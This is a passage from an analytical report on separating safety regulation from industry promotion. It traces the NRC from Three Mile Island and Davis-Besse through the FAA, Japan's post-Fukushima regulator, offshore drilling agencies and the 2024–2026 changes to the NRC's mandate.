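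NRC (1979) agreed with most of the Kemeny recommendations, but the agency disliked this plan. The commissioners told Congress that it would lead to "friction and distrust" without making plants any safer. Ahearne, the acting chairman, delivered their statement and recorded his disagreement with parts of the statement (*Statement of John F. Ahearne*). The commissioners were objecting to a loss of their own authority. GAO, which had less at stake, called the commission form "clearly superior" for deciding policy and supported a stronger chairman. In May 1980 Carter amended the plan to require the chairman to delegate staff appointments and routine administration to the executive director (Carter, 1980, *Amendments to Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980*).

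The choice between a single administrator and a commission affected the agency's independence from both the president and its own staff. An administrator whom the president could dismiss could more easily have imposed order on the staff and overruled officials who still thought like promoters, but would have been more exposed to a president who wanted plants built quickly. The commissioners had legal protection against dismissal, but their divided authority made the agency slow.

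Taking promotion out of the NRC's mandate did not protect it from presidential pressure to resume licensing. In December 1979, President Carter said that safety was his top priority and decided to appoint a new chairman from outside the NRC. In the same remarks, Carter (1979), in *President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island*, endorsed the agency's pause in licensing but urged the agency to end it within six months, because the country needed new plants to reduce its dependence on foreign oil.

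### Inspectors who work at the plant

Carter also told the NRC to speed up a programme, begun before the accident, to place a resident federal inspector at every reactor site. The Kemeny Commission had found that NRC inspectors often made no independent evaluation of a plant. A resident inspector works at the site every day and can watch a repair or a test, or ask an operator about an unusual reading, instead of relying on the company's account weeks later.

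Resident inspectors are government employees, so the plant's owner doesn't pay them or decide whether they are promoted. Working beside the same people for years could still make an inspector more sympathetic to them, and the NRC limits how long an inspector may stay at one site. Inspectors also have to recognise which of many small irregularities matters and report it to somebody who can act on it.

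### The industry's own inspectors

The Kemeny Commission thought better regulation would not be enough and told the industry to set and police its own standards. In 1979 the utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to it. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes the arrangement as "a form of self-regulation through peer review".

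INPO monitors data from each plant and periodically sends a team there that includes specialists on loan from other utilities. The team compares the plant with INPO's standards of excellence, which go beyond the legal minimum. If the team finds large enough gaps, INPO writes what it calls an "area for improvement", according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

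James Ellis, a former head of INPO, attributes its success partly to briefing chief executives on each inspection and giving plants numerical grades. The grades can affect what plants pay for insurance. They are confidential, but an executive whose plant does badly still has to face other executives in the industry. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) also credited the participation of top executives and "highly critical, yet private" reviews, more than federal authority or the threat of penalties.

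Under self-certification, assessors depend on the company they assess. INPO's visiting specialists work for other employers, who would suffer if the specialists missed a serious danger, because an accident at one plant can turn the public and regulators against all plants. Insurers also want an accurate grade because they would have to pay for the damage.

Peer review has its own conflicts of interest. An evaluator from one utility may be gentle with a plant whose staff will later evaluate hers. Confidentiality probably makes people more willing to admit mistakes, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether evaluators grade honestly. INPO cannot revoke a licence, so it depends on executives who care about its opinion and on a regulator that can act if they do not.

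INPO's record is encouraging but hard to interpret. American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island, and by 2010 the industry had operated at more than 90% of its capacity for three years. Camacho (2026) reported in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1998 modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns. But INPO began work while the NRC was also changing its rules and placing inspectors at plants, so it is impossible to tell from the national figures how much either body contributed to the improvement.

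Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that the agency had, "so to speak", delegated to INPO some of its authority over training in operations and maintenance. The qualification matters because INPO's evaluators do not issue licences in the NRC's name, whereas Boeing's employees do issue certificates in the FAA's. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer NRC inspections.

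That argument is weaker for companies outside INPO. In April 2026 Natura Resources was the only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors that had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Oklo hoped to join, while an adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. Some hesitation is natural, since most of the newcomers have never built a reactor. But the companies that founded INPO had just seen how another company's accident could harm them, and a start-up may not feel the same obligation.

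### Davis-Besse in 2002

By 2001 the NRC had operated without promotional duties for 26 years, the Davis-Besse plant had resident inspectors, and its operator, FirstEnergy, was a member of INPO. That August the NRC warned plants about cracks in the metal nozzles that carry control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel. If a crack spread far enough around a nozzle, pressure in the vessel could blow the nozzle out and let cooling water escape. The agency asked the most vulnerable plants, including Davis-Besse, to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why waiting would be safe.

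The plant had to shut down for an inspection, but FirstEnergy wanted to run it until the end of March 2002, when it planned to refuel. NRC staff drafted a shutdown order, which went to the commissioners on 21 November. Eight days later the head of the NRC's reactor office accepted a compromise: FirstEnergy would shut the plant down by 16 February and take extra precautions until then.

On 5 March, with the reactor shut down, workers discovered a hole the size of a football in the vessel's lid. Reactor cooling water, which contains boric acid, had leaked through a cracked nozzle and corroded through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held in the pressure. The NRC later fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million, the agency's largest fine at the time.

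The NRC's inspector general reported on the delay on 30 December 2002. He found that it was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy, and traced that desire to the NRC's goal of reducing unnecessary regulatory burden. He also found that the staff seemed to demand absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, when the proper test was whether they still had reasonable assurance that it was safe. He conceded that the staff had chosen the December deadline for practical reasons, not from scientific analysis.

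In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (2003), Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, replied for the commissioners, who unanimously rejected most of this. He pointed out that the original notice had let plants argue for a later date. The relevant experts had agreed unanimously that the nozzles posed no significant safety concern before 16 February, and the cracks turned out to be of the size and type they had predicted. The draft order was a precaution in case FirstEnergy failed to justify the delay. Nobody at the agency had known about the corroded lid, and Meserve called judging the decision by that damage "Monday-morning quarterbacking". He accepted only that the staff should have recorded their reasoning earlier and made sure they understood FirstEnergy's precautions. The staff did not publish the details of their safety evaluation until December 2002, a year after the decision.

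Meserve had a good answer to the charge that officials knowingly traded safety for money. If the experts honestly believed the delay was safe, it was reasonable to consider the cost to the company. His claim that the inspection had vindicated the experts is less convincing. They correctly predicted the cracks, but inspections can also reveal dangers nobody has predicted, as this one did.

GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) was more critical of the technical judgement. It found that the NRC's risk estimate was flawed and too low, yet still above the level the agency generally accepted. It also found that NRC inspectors had seen signs of leakage and corrosion at the plant but had not recognised their importance or fully reported them to colleagues. NRC (2004) objected that a draft of the audit was unbalanced. But the agency's own review, described in NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*,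 had reached a similar conclusion about the corrosion. The NRC, the plant and the industry had all failed to follow up on relevant operating experience, the same weakness the Kemeny Commission had found 23 years before.

FirstEnergy had also misled the agency. In 2006 it admitted that employees had made false statements to the NRC in the autumn of 2001 while arguing for the delay. It paid $28 million under a settlement with the Justice Department. Meserve had relied on the company's information when he defended the staff. An independent regulator with an inspector on site could still be deceived about a plant's condition, much as the FAA was about MCAS.

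In 2001 the NRC had no mandate to promote nuclear power, but it had set itself the goal of sparing companies unnecessary costs, partly in response to complaints that it was too cautious. That goal can be proper for a safety regulator. However, officials can calculate the cost of a shutdown in advance, while the benefit of inspecting a reactor depends on what they find. At Davis-Besse, they estimated the risk from the one fault they knew about and agreed to delay the inspection.

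## What happened when other regulators lost promotional duties?

The NRC's record after 1975 shows that a regulator without a promotional duty can still make serious mistakes, but one agency's history is weak evidence for a general rule. Governments have since separated the same duties at other agencies, to varying degrees. Congress changed a few words of the FAA's mandate but did not reorganize the agency. Japan created a new nuclear regulator. The US Interior Department split up its offshore drilling agency in 2011 and recombined most of it in 2026.

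### The FAA's mandate in 1958 and 1996

The FAA had a dual mandate from the start. In the *Federal Aviation Act of 1958*, Congress told the agency's administrator to regulate air commerce so as "to best promote its development and safety". The conflict between the two duties was milder than at the AEC, because the FAA did not design or build the aircraft it certified.

On 11 May 1996, ValuJet flight 592 caught fire in its cargo hold and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. The crash drew criticism of the FAA's dual mandate to promote aviation and regulate its safety, according to FLYING's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* Congress amended the mandate that October, in a section of *104th Congress Public Law 264* headed "Elimination of dual mandate".

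| Subject | From 1958 | From 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest priority | None stated | "assigning, maintaining, and enhancing safety and security as the highest priorities" |
| Regulating air commerce | In the way that best promotes its development and safety | In the way that best promotes its safety |
| Civil aeronautics | Promotion, encouragement and development | Encouragement and development, "including new aviation technology" |
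| Separate duty of the administrator | Encourage the development of civil aeronautics and air commerce | Encourage the development of civil aeronautics and the safety of air commerce |

The section changed less than its heading implied. The House had voted to strike the promotional language from both provisions, while the Senate wanted to keep the duty to develop aviation and add safety to it. The final law took one provision from each bill. The U.S. Code therefore still requires the administrator to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics", and it also directs the FAA to encourage construction at congested airports. The Reason Foundation's *Fixing FAA's air traffic control safety conflict* correctly states that the duty to promote air commerce was removed in 1996, but leaves out the surviving duty towards civil aeronautics. It adds that the FAA must still promote commercial space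 transport as well as regulate it.

According to the U.S. Congress conference report, the negotiators wanted the provision "to address any public perceptions" that promotion might conflict with safety, and did not intend it to require any change in the FAA's organisation or functions. The new ranking did give officials something to cite when a safety rule threatened to slow the industry's growth. But the same people went on doing the same jobs, so the amendment is a poor test of what a real separation would do.

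### When the FAA called companies its customers

During George W. Bush's presidency, the FAA adopted a business model for judging its own performance and began calling the airlines and aircraft manufacturers it regulated "customers", according to AviationPros' *FAA Says Airlines Are No Longer its 'Customers'* (2009).

The word "customer" was accurate for part of the agency's work. The FAA runs air traffic control, and an airline waiting for a take-off slot is a customer in the ordinary sense. The National Civil Aviation Review Commission, created by the 1996 law, had complained in its *NCARC Preliminary Report on FAA Funding* that the agency was out of touch with "its customers' needs", but that report dealt largely with money and air traffic. When an inspector checks the same airline's repairs, she is working for the passengers, and the airline may well prefer that she find no problems.

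In 2006 and 2007, Southwest Airlines made nearly 60,000 flights with aircraft that had missed required inspections for fuselage cracks. It reported the lapse under the FAA's voluntary disclosure policy but did not ground the aircraft at once, and they made another 1,451 flights. When Southwest inspected them, it found cracks in six. According to FAA testimony published by the U.S. Department of Transportation, the FAA's inspector for the airline had given his "implicit consent" to those additional flights.

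Other inspectors blamed policy. They told Congress in April 2008 that an FAA programme called the Customer Service Initiative had encouraged them to treat airlines as customers. The Washington Times (2008) reported that one of them, Douglas Peters, said the real customer was "the person sitting in the seat". Five days after the hearing, three House Democrats accused FAA officials of giving misleading testimony about whether headquarters had ordered staff to present the initiative to every airline and repair station, according to The Honolulu Advertiser's *FAA under fire for 'misleading' maintenance testimony* (2008). If headquarters did give that order, the attitude came from the FAA's leadership and was not just one inspector's personal failing.

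The FAA could point to good results. The Sun Journal (2008) noted that airlines had the best safety record in their history, but also reported fears of a "cozy relationship" between them and the agency. An internal FAA audit found that airlines had carried out 98% of the safety repairs and directives the agency had ordered. This is reassuring about the airlines, but it does not show how inspectors responded when they found the other 2%. The agency also proposed a $10.2 million penalty against Southwest in March 2008.

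In September 2009 a new administrator, Randy Babbitt, replaced the word "customer" with "stakeholder" and announced an office for safety and whistleblower complaints. The office was the more useful change because it gave worried inspectors a place to report their concerns.

These incidents concerned airlines. For manufacturers, the evidence from this period is mostly the label "customer" itself, and stronger evidence came a decade later from the inquiries into the 737 MAX. Still, the customer programme shows that managers adopted a commercial view of their work within a few years of the law making safety the highest priority. This does not justify blaming the remaining duty to encourage aviation, since the managers seem to have borrowed the idea from business.

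### Accident investigation

Under the Air Commerce Act of 1926, a single branch of the Commerce Department certified aircraft, licensed pilots and investigated crashes. An investigator who traced a crash to a weak rule would have been criticising his own colleagues. By 1958 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which was separate from the FAA, investigated crashes. But the board also regulated the airlines' routes and fares, and the U.S. Congress had given it and the FAA the same duty to promote civil aeronautics, in the same words.

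The NTSB took over investigations in 1967, at first within the new Department of Transportation. Congress made it fully independent in 1975. It does not promote aviation and cannot make rules, so it has little to defend when a rule proves inadequate.

The ValuJet crash shows that an independent investigator can expose a regulator's mistake but can't make the regulator act before people die. After a cargo fire on another airliner in 1988, the NTSB urged the FAA to require smoke detectors and fire-extinguishing systems in holds of this type. The FAA declined because it judged that the benefits didn't justify the cost. When the ValuJet aircraft burned eight years later, the NTSB named the FAA's failure to require this equipment as one of the causes. An investigator employed by the FAA would have found it much harder to publish that finding. The FAA required the equipment in 1998.

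### Japan before and after Fukushima

From 2001 Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, which reported in July 2012.

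The Kurokawa commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). It found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power, but TEPCO did not protect the plant and the regulators did not require it to. The commission considered NISA's independence from the ministry and the power companies a sham. It also described regulatory capture, in which companies used their greater expertise to delay or weaken new rules. Moving NISA to another building would not have closed that gap in expertise. The commission warned that renaming institutions or replacing their leaders would not be enough.

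Japan had already joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety when it placed NISA inside the ministry that promoted nuclear energy. The convention, in force since October 1996, requires members to ensure an "effective separation" between the regulator and any body concerned with promoting or using nuclear energy. It carries no penalties, though critics can cite it as a standard. Members submit reports and question one another about them, normally every three years, and each decides in the first instance what "effective" means. A country can claim to comply if its regulator has its own name and staff, even if a minister with other goals controls the regulator's budget and its officials' careers.

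The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced NISA in September 2012. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent, and the agency is administratively part of the Environment Ministry. Much of its first staff came from NISA, just as the NRC's had come from the AEC. Japan therefore barred officials from returning to the ministries that promote nuclear power, with some exceptions in the early years. The rule gives officials less reason to please their former employers.

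The new agency has made decisions that cost power companies a great deal:

- In July 2013 it introduced stricter standards and applied them to existing plants, which the Kemeny Commission had found the NRC reluctant to do.
- In March 2020 a reactor at Sendai had to shut down because its owner had missed the NRA's deadline for building anti-terrorism facilities.
- From April 2021 to December 2023 the NRA in effect barred TEPCO from running its largest plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, because of security failures.
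- In November 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because an active fault might lie beneath it. This was its first refusal under the 2013 standards.

The early decisions are weaker evidence than they look, because even a regulator inside the old ministry might have been strict after three meltdowns. The Tsuruga refusal is stronger evidence, since by 2024 the government wanted more reactors running.

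Japan has also moved one power back from the regulator to the economy ministry, which promotes nuclear energy. The limit on a reactor's working life, normally 40 years with one extension of up to 20, used to be in the law that the NRA administers. In February 2023 the NRA's commissioners voted four to one to accept a government plan to remove it from that law. The dissenter, Akira Ishiwatari, said he could not regard the change as an improvement in safety. Parliament then gave the decision on operating life to the ministry, which may now exclude years when a reactor stood idle for reasons such as the NRA's reviews. The NRA must still approve the condition of older reactors at least every ten years, so it can stop an unsafe one. A review that the International House of Japan (2022) published a decade after the accident still included among its themes the need for regulation "independent of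 politics and the operators".

### Offshore drilling

The Minerals Management Service leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's revenue from them and enforced safety rules on their rigs. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and caused an enormous oil spill. The Obama administration dissolved the agency and, in 2011, divided leasing and safety between two bureaus of the Interior Department, with a separate office for revenue. The aim was to remove the old agency's "sometimes conflicting missions", according to Newsday.

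The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management now handled leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement inspected the rigs. Both still answered to the Interior Secretary, much as the AEC's developers and regulators had answered to the same commissioners. In February 2016, more than four years after the split, GAO reported that the safety bureau had still made only limited progress in improving its investigations and enforcement.

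On 10 July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order merging the two bureaus into a Marine Minerals Administration, Stevenson (2026) reported in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*. The U.S. Department of the Interior cites safety, efficiency and better oversight as its reasons in *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*. It also says it will keep all existing safety standards, according to Offshore's *US Department of Interior to place BSEE, BOEM under new Marine Minerals*.

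Closer coordination could help, for example if the people planning a lease learned sooner what inspectors had found nearby. Critics object that the merger recreates the conflict the split was meant to remove. Two days before Burgum signed, senior Democrats asked GAO to investigate whether it could weaken oversight (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, 2026). But some lawmakers had seemed unfamiliar with the plan when it became public in April (*Lawmakers greet remarriage of offshore energy agencies with concern, shrugs*, 2026). Sixteen years after the spill, few people outside the field were paying attention. An Interior Secretary had ordered the original split, so a successor could undo it with another order. The separation of the NRC from the AEC is better protected because Congress made it by statute.

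### What so few cases can prove

Three Mile Island disproved any claim that separation guarantees safety, but it is far harder to show whether separation helps.

Governments made most of these changes after a disaster, when public attention was high and money was easier to find. They usually also rewrote the safety rules and replaced senior officials, so any improvement could have come from those measures. Disasters are also rare, so an industry will often go years without another one whatever its regulator does. Because legislators seldom break up an agency that seems to be working, a list of reformed regulators leaves out any that combined the two duties without trouble.

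A calculation with invented numbers shows how little a quiet period proves. Suppose an industry has one disaster every 20 years on average, and disasters occur at random. If a reform achieves nothing, the chance of ten years without a disaster is

e^(−10/20) ≈ 61%.

If the reform halves the risk, the chance of a quiet decade rises to e^(−10/40) ≈ 78%. That is only about 1.3 times the chance if the reform has no effect.

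Regulators' decisions are better evidence because there are thousands of them. Researchers could compare how often an agency refuses an application, how long it lets a company postpone a repair, and how often managers overrule their specialists, before and after a change of mandate. The comparison is most useful when the rules stay the same and no recent accident has caused alarm. The offshore merger comes close to meeting those conditions, if the Interior Department keeps its promise not to change the safety standards. A fall in penalties or stop-work orders after July 2026 would not be enough to show that the merger had weakened enforcement, since the rigs might have become safer or the administration more lenient for other reasons. Having outside experts reinspect a random sample of rigs would help to distinguish between these explanations.

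## Why have promotional duties returned to the NRC?

Congress gave the NRC a single mandate in 1974 so that the people judging reactors would not also promote them. Fifty years later, many politicians in both parties thought the agency had become too cautious. In 2024 Congress told the NRC not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. In 2025 President Trump went further and ordered it to help the industry grow.

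### The case against a safety-only regulator

If a reactor melts down, the public knows which agency licensed it, but no one holds an inquiry when a company gives up on a safe reactor because approval would take too long. Officials who expect blame only for accidents will tend to ask for further analysis, like the regulator in the approval-threshold example who counts all of the harm but only a fifth of the benefit.

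This caution can also lead to deaths. A region without a reactor still needs electricity, and if it burns coal instead, the pollution makes people ill. Those illnesses never appear in the NRC's records. Someone who cared only about safety could therefore want the NRC to consider what replaces the plants it rejects.

Trump made a version of this argument in Executive Order 14300 of 23 May 2025, which the Federal Register published as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). He accused the NRC of trying to insulate Americans from "the most remote risks" while ignoring the costs. His main evidence was that between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorised 133 reactors that were later completed. The NRC has authorised far fewer since then, and only two of those have entered commercial operation.

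### Did the NRC stop companies from building?

The count is weaker evidence than it looks. The years up to 1978 include the NRC's first four, and the country had only 43 reactors in 1974, so many of the 133 must have received their operating licences from the NRC. The slump also began before Three Mile Island. Utilities were already cancelling orders in the mid-1970s, when demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected and high interest rates made long projects expensive. If the NRC authorised other reactors after 1978 that never entered service, a lack of permission can't explain why they didn't.

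A second wave of applications ended much the same way. In 2007 the NRC expected at least 20 applications for 29 reactors, and by 2010 it had grown to about 4,000 employees. Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an article sympathetic to the recent reforms, reports that licensing two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia took nearly four years and that most of the other applications never led to a working reactor. Building the Vogtle reactors then took more than a decade and cost over $30 billion, more than twice the original estimate. Two reactors of the same design in South Carolina also had NRC licences, but their owners abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion.

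Regulation can add to those costs after the NRC issues a licence. A builder may need the agency's permission to change a detail of an approved design. The NRC now accepts that some changes that needed permission at Vogtle "may not have been important to safety", according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

The best evidence of excessive delay comes from recent reviews. The NRC planned to spend 27 months reviewing a construction permit for TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming and took 18. It approved the first BWRX-300, a small modular reactor, in 14 months, against an earlier estimate of 36. These wide margins suggest that the old schedules included a good deal of avoidable waiting. The times can't fairly be compared with Vogtle's four years, because Vogtle's licence covered operation as well as construction. Until the new reactors run, it will be hard to judge whether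 the faster reviews were equally thorough.

A new mission may not deserve much of the credit for results like TerraPower's permit. Judi Greenwald, who heads the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that supports new reactors, cited the permit as a sign of what staff could achieve under the existing rules. She attributed such results to disciplined project management and clear communication with applicants (POWER, 2026).

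In the order, Trump also claimed that the NRC's hourly fees reward delay, because a longer review brings in more money. It is doubtful that the NRC has this incentive, because Congress sets its budget and the agency recovers most of it from the companies it regulates. Billing one applicant for more hours mainly changes who pays. The fees are still a burden on a start-up, which can't predict how many hours the staff will need and has no income from a reactor. Congress had already reduced the hourly rate for developers of advanced reactors in 2024.

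Licensing was probably slower than it needed to be, but cost overruns and weak demand explain more of the long halt. Faster licensing will help most where a company already has the money and the customers to build. In November 2026 the NRC issued a construction permit for four reactors at one of Dow's chemical plants in Texas, but Dow replied that it had not yet decided whether to build them.

### What Congress required in 2024

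President Biden signed the Accelerating Deployment of Versatile, Advanced Nuclear for Clean Energy Act, or ADVANCE Act, on 9 July 2024. Section 501 gave the NRC a year to update its mission statement. The new statement had to commit the agency to regulating "in a manner that is efficient and does not unnecessarily limit" either "the civilian use of radioactive materials and deployment of nuclear energy" or the benefits of that use to society. The Act also required the statement to remain consistent with the laws of 1954 and 1974, including the NRC's duty to provide reasonable assurance of adequate protection.

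The NRC's lawyers drafted four versions of the mission statement, all of which kept close to the statute by promising not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily. The commissioners preferred a stronger verb, and all five used some form of "enable" in their votes (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2025). Under the wording they adopted on 24 January 2025, the NRC protects the public and advances national security "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of civilian nuclear technologies and radioactive materials. The statement also calls for efficient and reliable licensing and oversight.

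Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which had challenged the AEC's cooling rules, objected before the Act passed. In *“ADVANCE Act” Actually a Retreat on Nuclear Power Safety* (Lyman, 2024), he wrote that Congress was about to "erase 50 years of independent nuclear safety oversight". That overstates what the Act did, since it left the five-member commission in place and kept its safety duty. But Lyman had reason to worry about how the agency would interpret its new instructions, as the commissioners went further than Congress had asked, months before Trump issued his order.

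### Not hindering an industry and promoting it

| Document | What it asks of the NRC |
|---|---|
| Mission statement, 2022 | "reasonable assurance of adequate protection of public health and safety" |
| ADVANCE Act, 2024 | Regulation that "does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits |
| Mission statement, January 2025 | Protection "by enabling" safe use and deployment |
| Executive Order 14300, May 2025 | A mission that "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety" |

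Suppose an applicant asks to skip an expensive valve test. An official with a duty not to hinder the industry asks whether the test would reveal anything important about safety. If it would, she requires it, whatever the effect on the project. An official with a duty to promote the industry also has to ask whether the company can afford the test, and if it can't, that counts as a reason to skip it.

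The ADVANCE Act creates the first kind of duty. Its effect depends heavily on the word "unnecessarily", because officials themselves decide what is necessary. At Davis-Besse in 2001, a similar goal of sparing companies needless costs helped to delay an inspection. Still, a regulator can refuse an unsafe reactor without breaching the Act.

Trump's order combines the two kinds. It requires the NRC to decide within 18 months on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and within a year on an application to keep an existing one running. The NRC gets more time only if the applicant is at fault. It can meet a deadline by rejecting the application, so a deadline is mainly a duty not to hinder. The order enforces the deadlines by capping the hourly fees the NRC can recover, which is more troubling. If a difficult safety question arises in the seventeenth month, the NRC may have to choose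 between working on it without payment and deciding before it has an answer.

The NRC must consider the benefits of nuclear power to the economy and national security alongside safety, health and the environment. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) describes this as "balancing safety concerns with the benefits of nuclear energy". This could correct the bias that the order's defenders complain about. But it requires the NRC to judge how much the country needs reactors, when its expertise is in whether they are safe.

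The capacity goal is promotional. The order makes it national policy to expand nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050, and directs the NRC to be guided by that policy when it rewrites its rules. Adding 300 gigawatts between 2026 and 2050 would mean 12.5 a year, or about 11 reactors the size of Vogtle's. In the years the order cites as a model, the country authorised between five and six reactors a year, many of them smaller. The same list of policies includes maintaining the country's reputation for nuclear safety, so the order does not direct officials to ignore danger, but being careful could cause them to miss the capacity target.

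The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has been somewhat noncommittal about the target. When reporters asked him in May 2026 whether the agency was on track to meet it, he declined to forecast and said the NRC would have "the licensing frameworks in place" when companies were ready to apply, according to POWER (2026).

### The president's power over the commission

Independent commissions had long been able to issue rules without White House approval. Trump ended this in February 2025, and the NRC must now send its major rules for review to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the president's budget office. The review can catch rules whose costs exceed their benefits. It also lets a president with a target for nuclear capacity delay a safety rule or press for changes before the public sees the text.

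In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat who had chaired the NRC until that January. Hanson said Trump had removed him without cause. The law protected commissioners from such removal, so the dismissal looked unlawful at the time.

The dismissal of an NRC commissioner would be much harder to challenge today. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, that Trump had lawfully dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The law protecting them listed the same grounds for dismissal as the NRC's. According to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026), the Court left room for such protection only at an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". The case was not about the NRC, but an agency that issues licences and fines companies is unlikely to fit that description.

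Supporters of the ruling can argue that voters should be able to hold a president responsible for what agencies do. They could cite the Kemeny Commission's proposal for a single administrator whom the president could dismiss at will. But a president who has ordered a fourfold expansion of nuclear capacity could use that power to remove a commissioner who is slowing it.

Nieh, whom Trump made chairman in January 2026, denies that the agency has lost its autonomy. He told an energy conference that "independence does not mean isolation" and that rising demand for power required regulators to act faster (Acharya, 2026). Allison Macfarlane, a former chair, cited the collusion before Fukushima and warned that if politics stops a regulator from doing its job properly, "the entire country is at risk" (Nilsen, 2026).

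### Fewer people and fewer checks

The NRC's workforce fell from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026. The agency dismissed only four people, and most of those who left retired or resigned. Some may have gone because the order called for staff cuts, but the totals don't show how many. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the NRC was losing its "very senior, most experienced folks" and would replace them with "interns and fellows", according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*.

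GAO, Congress's auditor, interviewed officials and outsiders for its September 2026 report *Nuclear Power*, and most said they were not worried about the NRC's ability to ensure safety. But the report found that the agency had hardly used the new powers Congress gave it to hire and keep staff. In two years it had awarded performance bonuses to 18 people, and it had not used its powers to hire directly or offer higher pay. The NRC could have done more to limit its staff losses.

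Some of the planned cuts would affect people whose job is to find mistakes. The White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut 24.2% of the funding for the NRC's inspector general, who criticised the agency over Davis-Besse. An internal document that Nilsen saw proposed cutting annual inspection hours at existing plants by 40%, though the resident inspectors would stay. One employee told her that NRC inspectors had "found stuff the plants did not find". Plants with good records may need fewer visits, but cutting hours across the whole fleet would make the NRC rely more on companies to find their own mistakes.

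The NRC is also narrowing the role of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that dates from 1957. Under a rule published on 17 November 2026, the committee will no longer routinely review licence renewals. It will also lose its right to propose a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The committee's chairman supported the change, and its members will have more time for unfamiliar designs. The NRC estimates the total savings at $16.1 million, which is a small gain for giving up a formal way for outside experts to raise problems the agency has overlooked.

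### Reactors approved by the Energy Department

On the day he signed the NRC order, Trump also ordered the Energy Department to approve test reactors itself. The department descends from ERDA, which inherited the AEC's promotional work. The second order, *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (Federal Register, 2025), argues that a reactor serves research if the department sufficiently controls it and it produces no commercial electricity. Such a reactor does not need an NRC licence. The order also set a goal of starting chain reactions in at least three reactors by 4 July 2026.

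For each application, the Energy Secretary assigns a team to help the applicant. The team includes representatives of every office in the department that has authority to oppose the application, and all members report directly to the Secretary. Even the AEC kept its safety reviewers apart from its developers after 1961.

Four reactors met the deadline, the last of them 20 minutes after midnight on 4 July. The Department of Energy (2026) called it "yet another win for the American nuclear energy renaissance", which would be an odd thing for a safety regulator to say.

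The risks so far have probably been small, because these were mostly zero-power tests, in which a chain reaction sustains itself while producing almost no heat, and three of the four took place at the Idaho National Laboratory. Developers also need somewhere to test prototypes, and the results are more useful than untested calculations. The fourth reactor, Valar Atomics' Ward 250 in Utah, deserves more attention because it was the first that the department had authorised outside its national laboratories, and the company had started raising the reactor's power by late June, according to POWER's *Valar Atomic’s Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical* (2026).

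In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants for commercial reactor licences reuse data and analysis from demonstration reactors run by the Energy and Defense Departments. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* lists the reactor developers Valar Atomics and Deep Fission among the rule's supporters. The Union of Concerned Scientists and two state energy bodies were among the sceptics, and some opponents feared that the NRC would accept the other departments' lower standards. The agency added a passage confirming that applicants must still meet all the NRC's requirements, and said that nothing in the rule "allows the NRC to forego an independent review".

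That promise is hard to reconcile with Trump's order, under which the NRC should look only at new risks and not revisit those the other departments have already addressed. The NRC can use anyone's measurement of how fuel behaved at a given temperature, provided its staff can check how the measurement was made, but a judgement that the fuel is safe enough also depends on how much risk the person judging will accept. At a Senate hearing in May, Nieh said the NRC would not repeat the Energy Department's fuel tests, and he gave no direct answer when senators asked how it would check the data.

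More disclosure would help outsiders judge the Energy Department's nuclear authorisations. On 11 November the House passed a bill by voice vote that would require the department to publish more about some of them (Keith, 2026, *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures*).

### New rules and permits by November 2026

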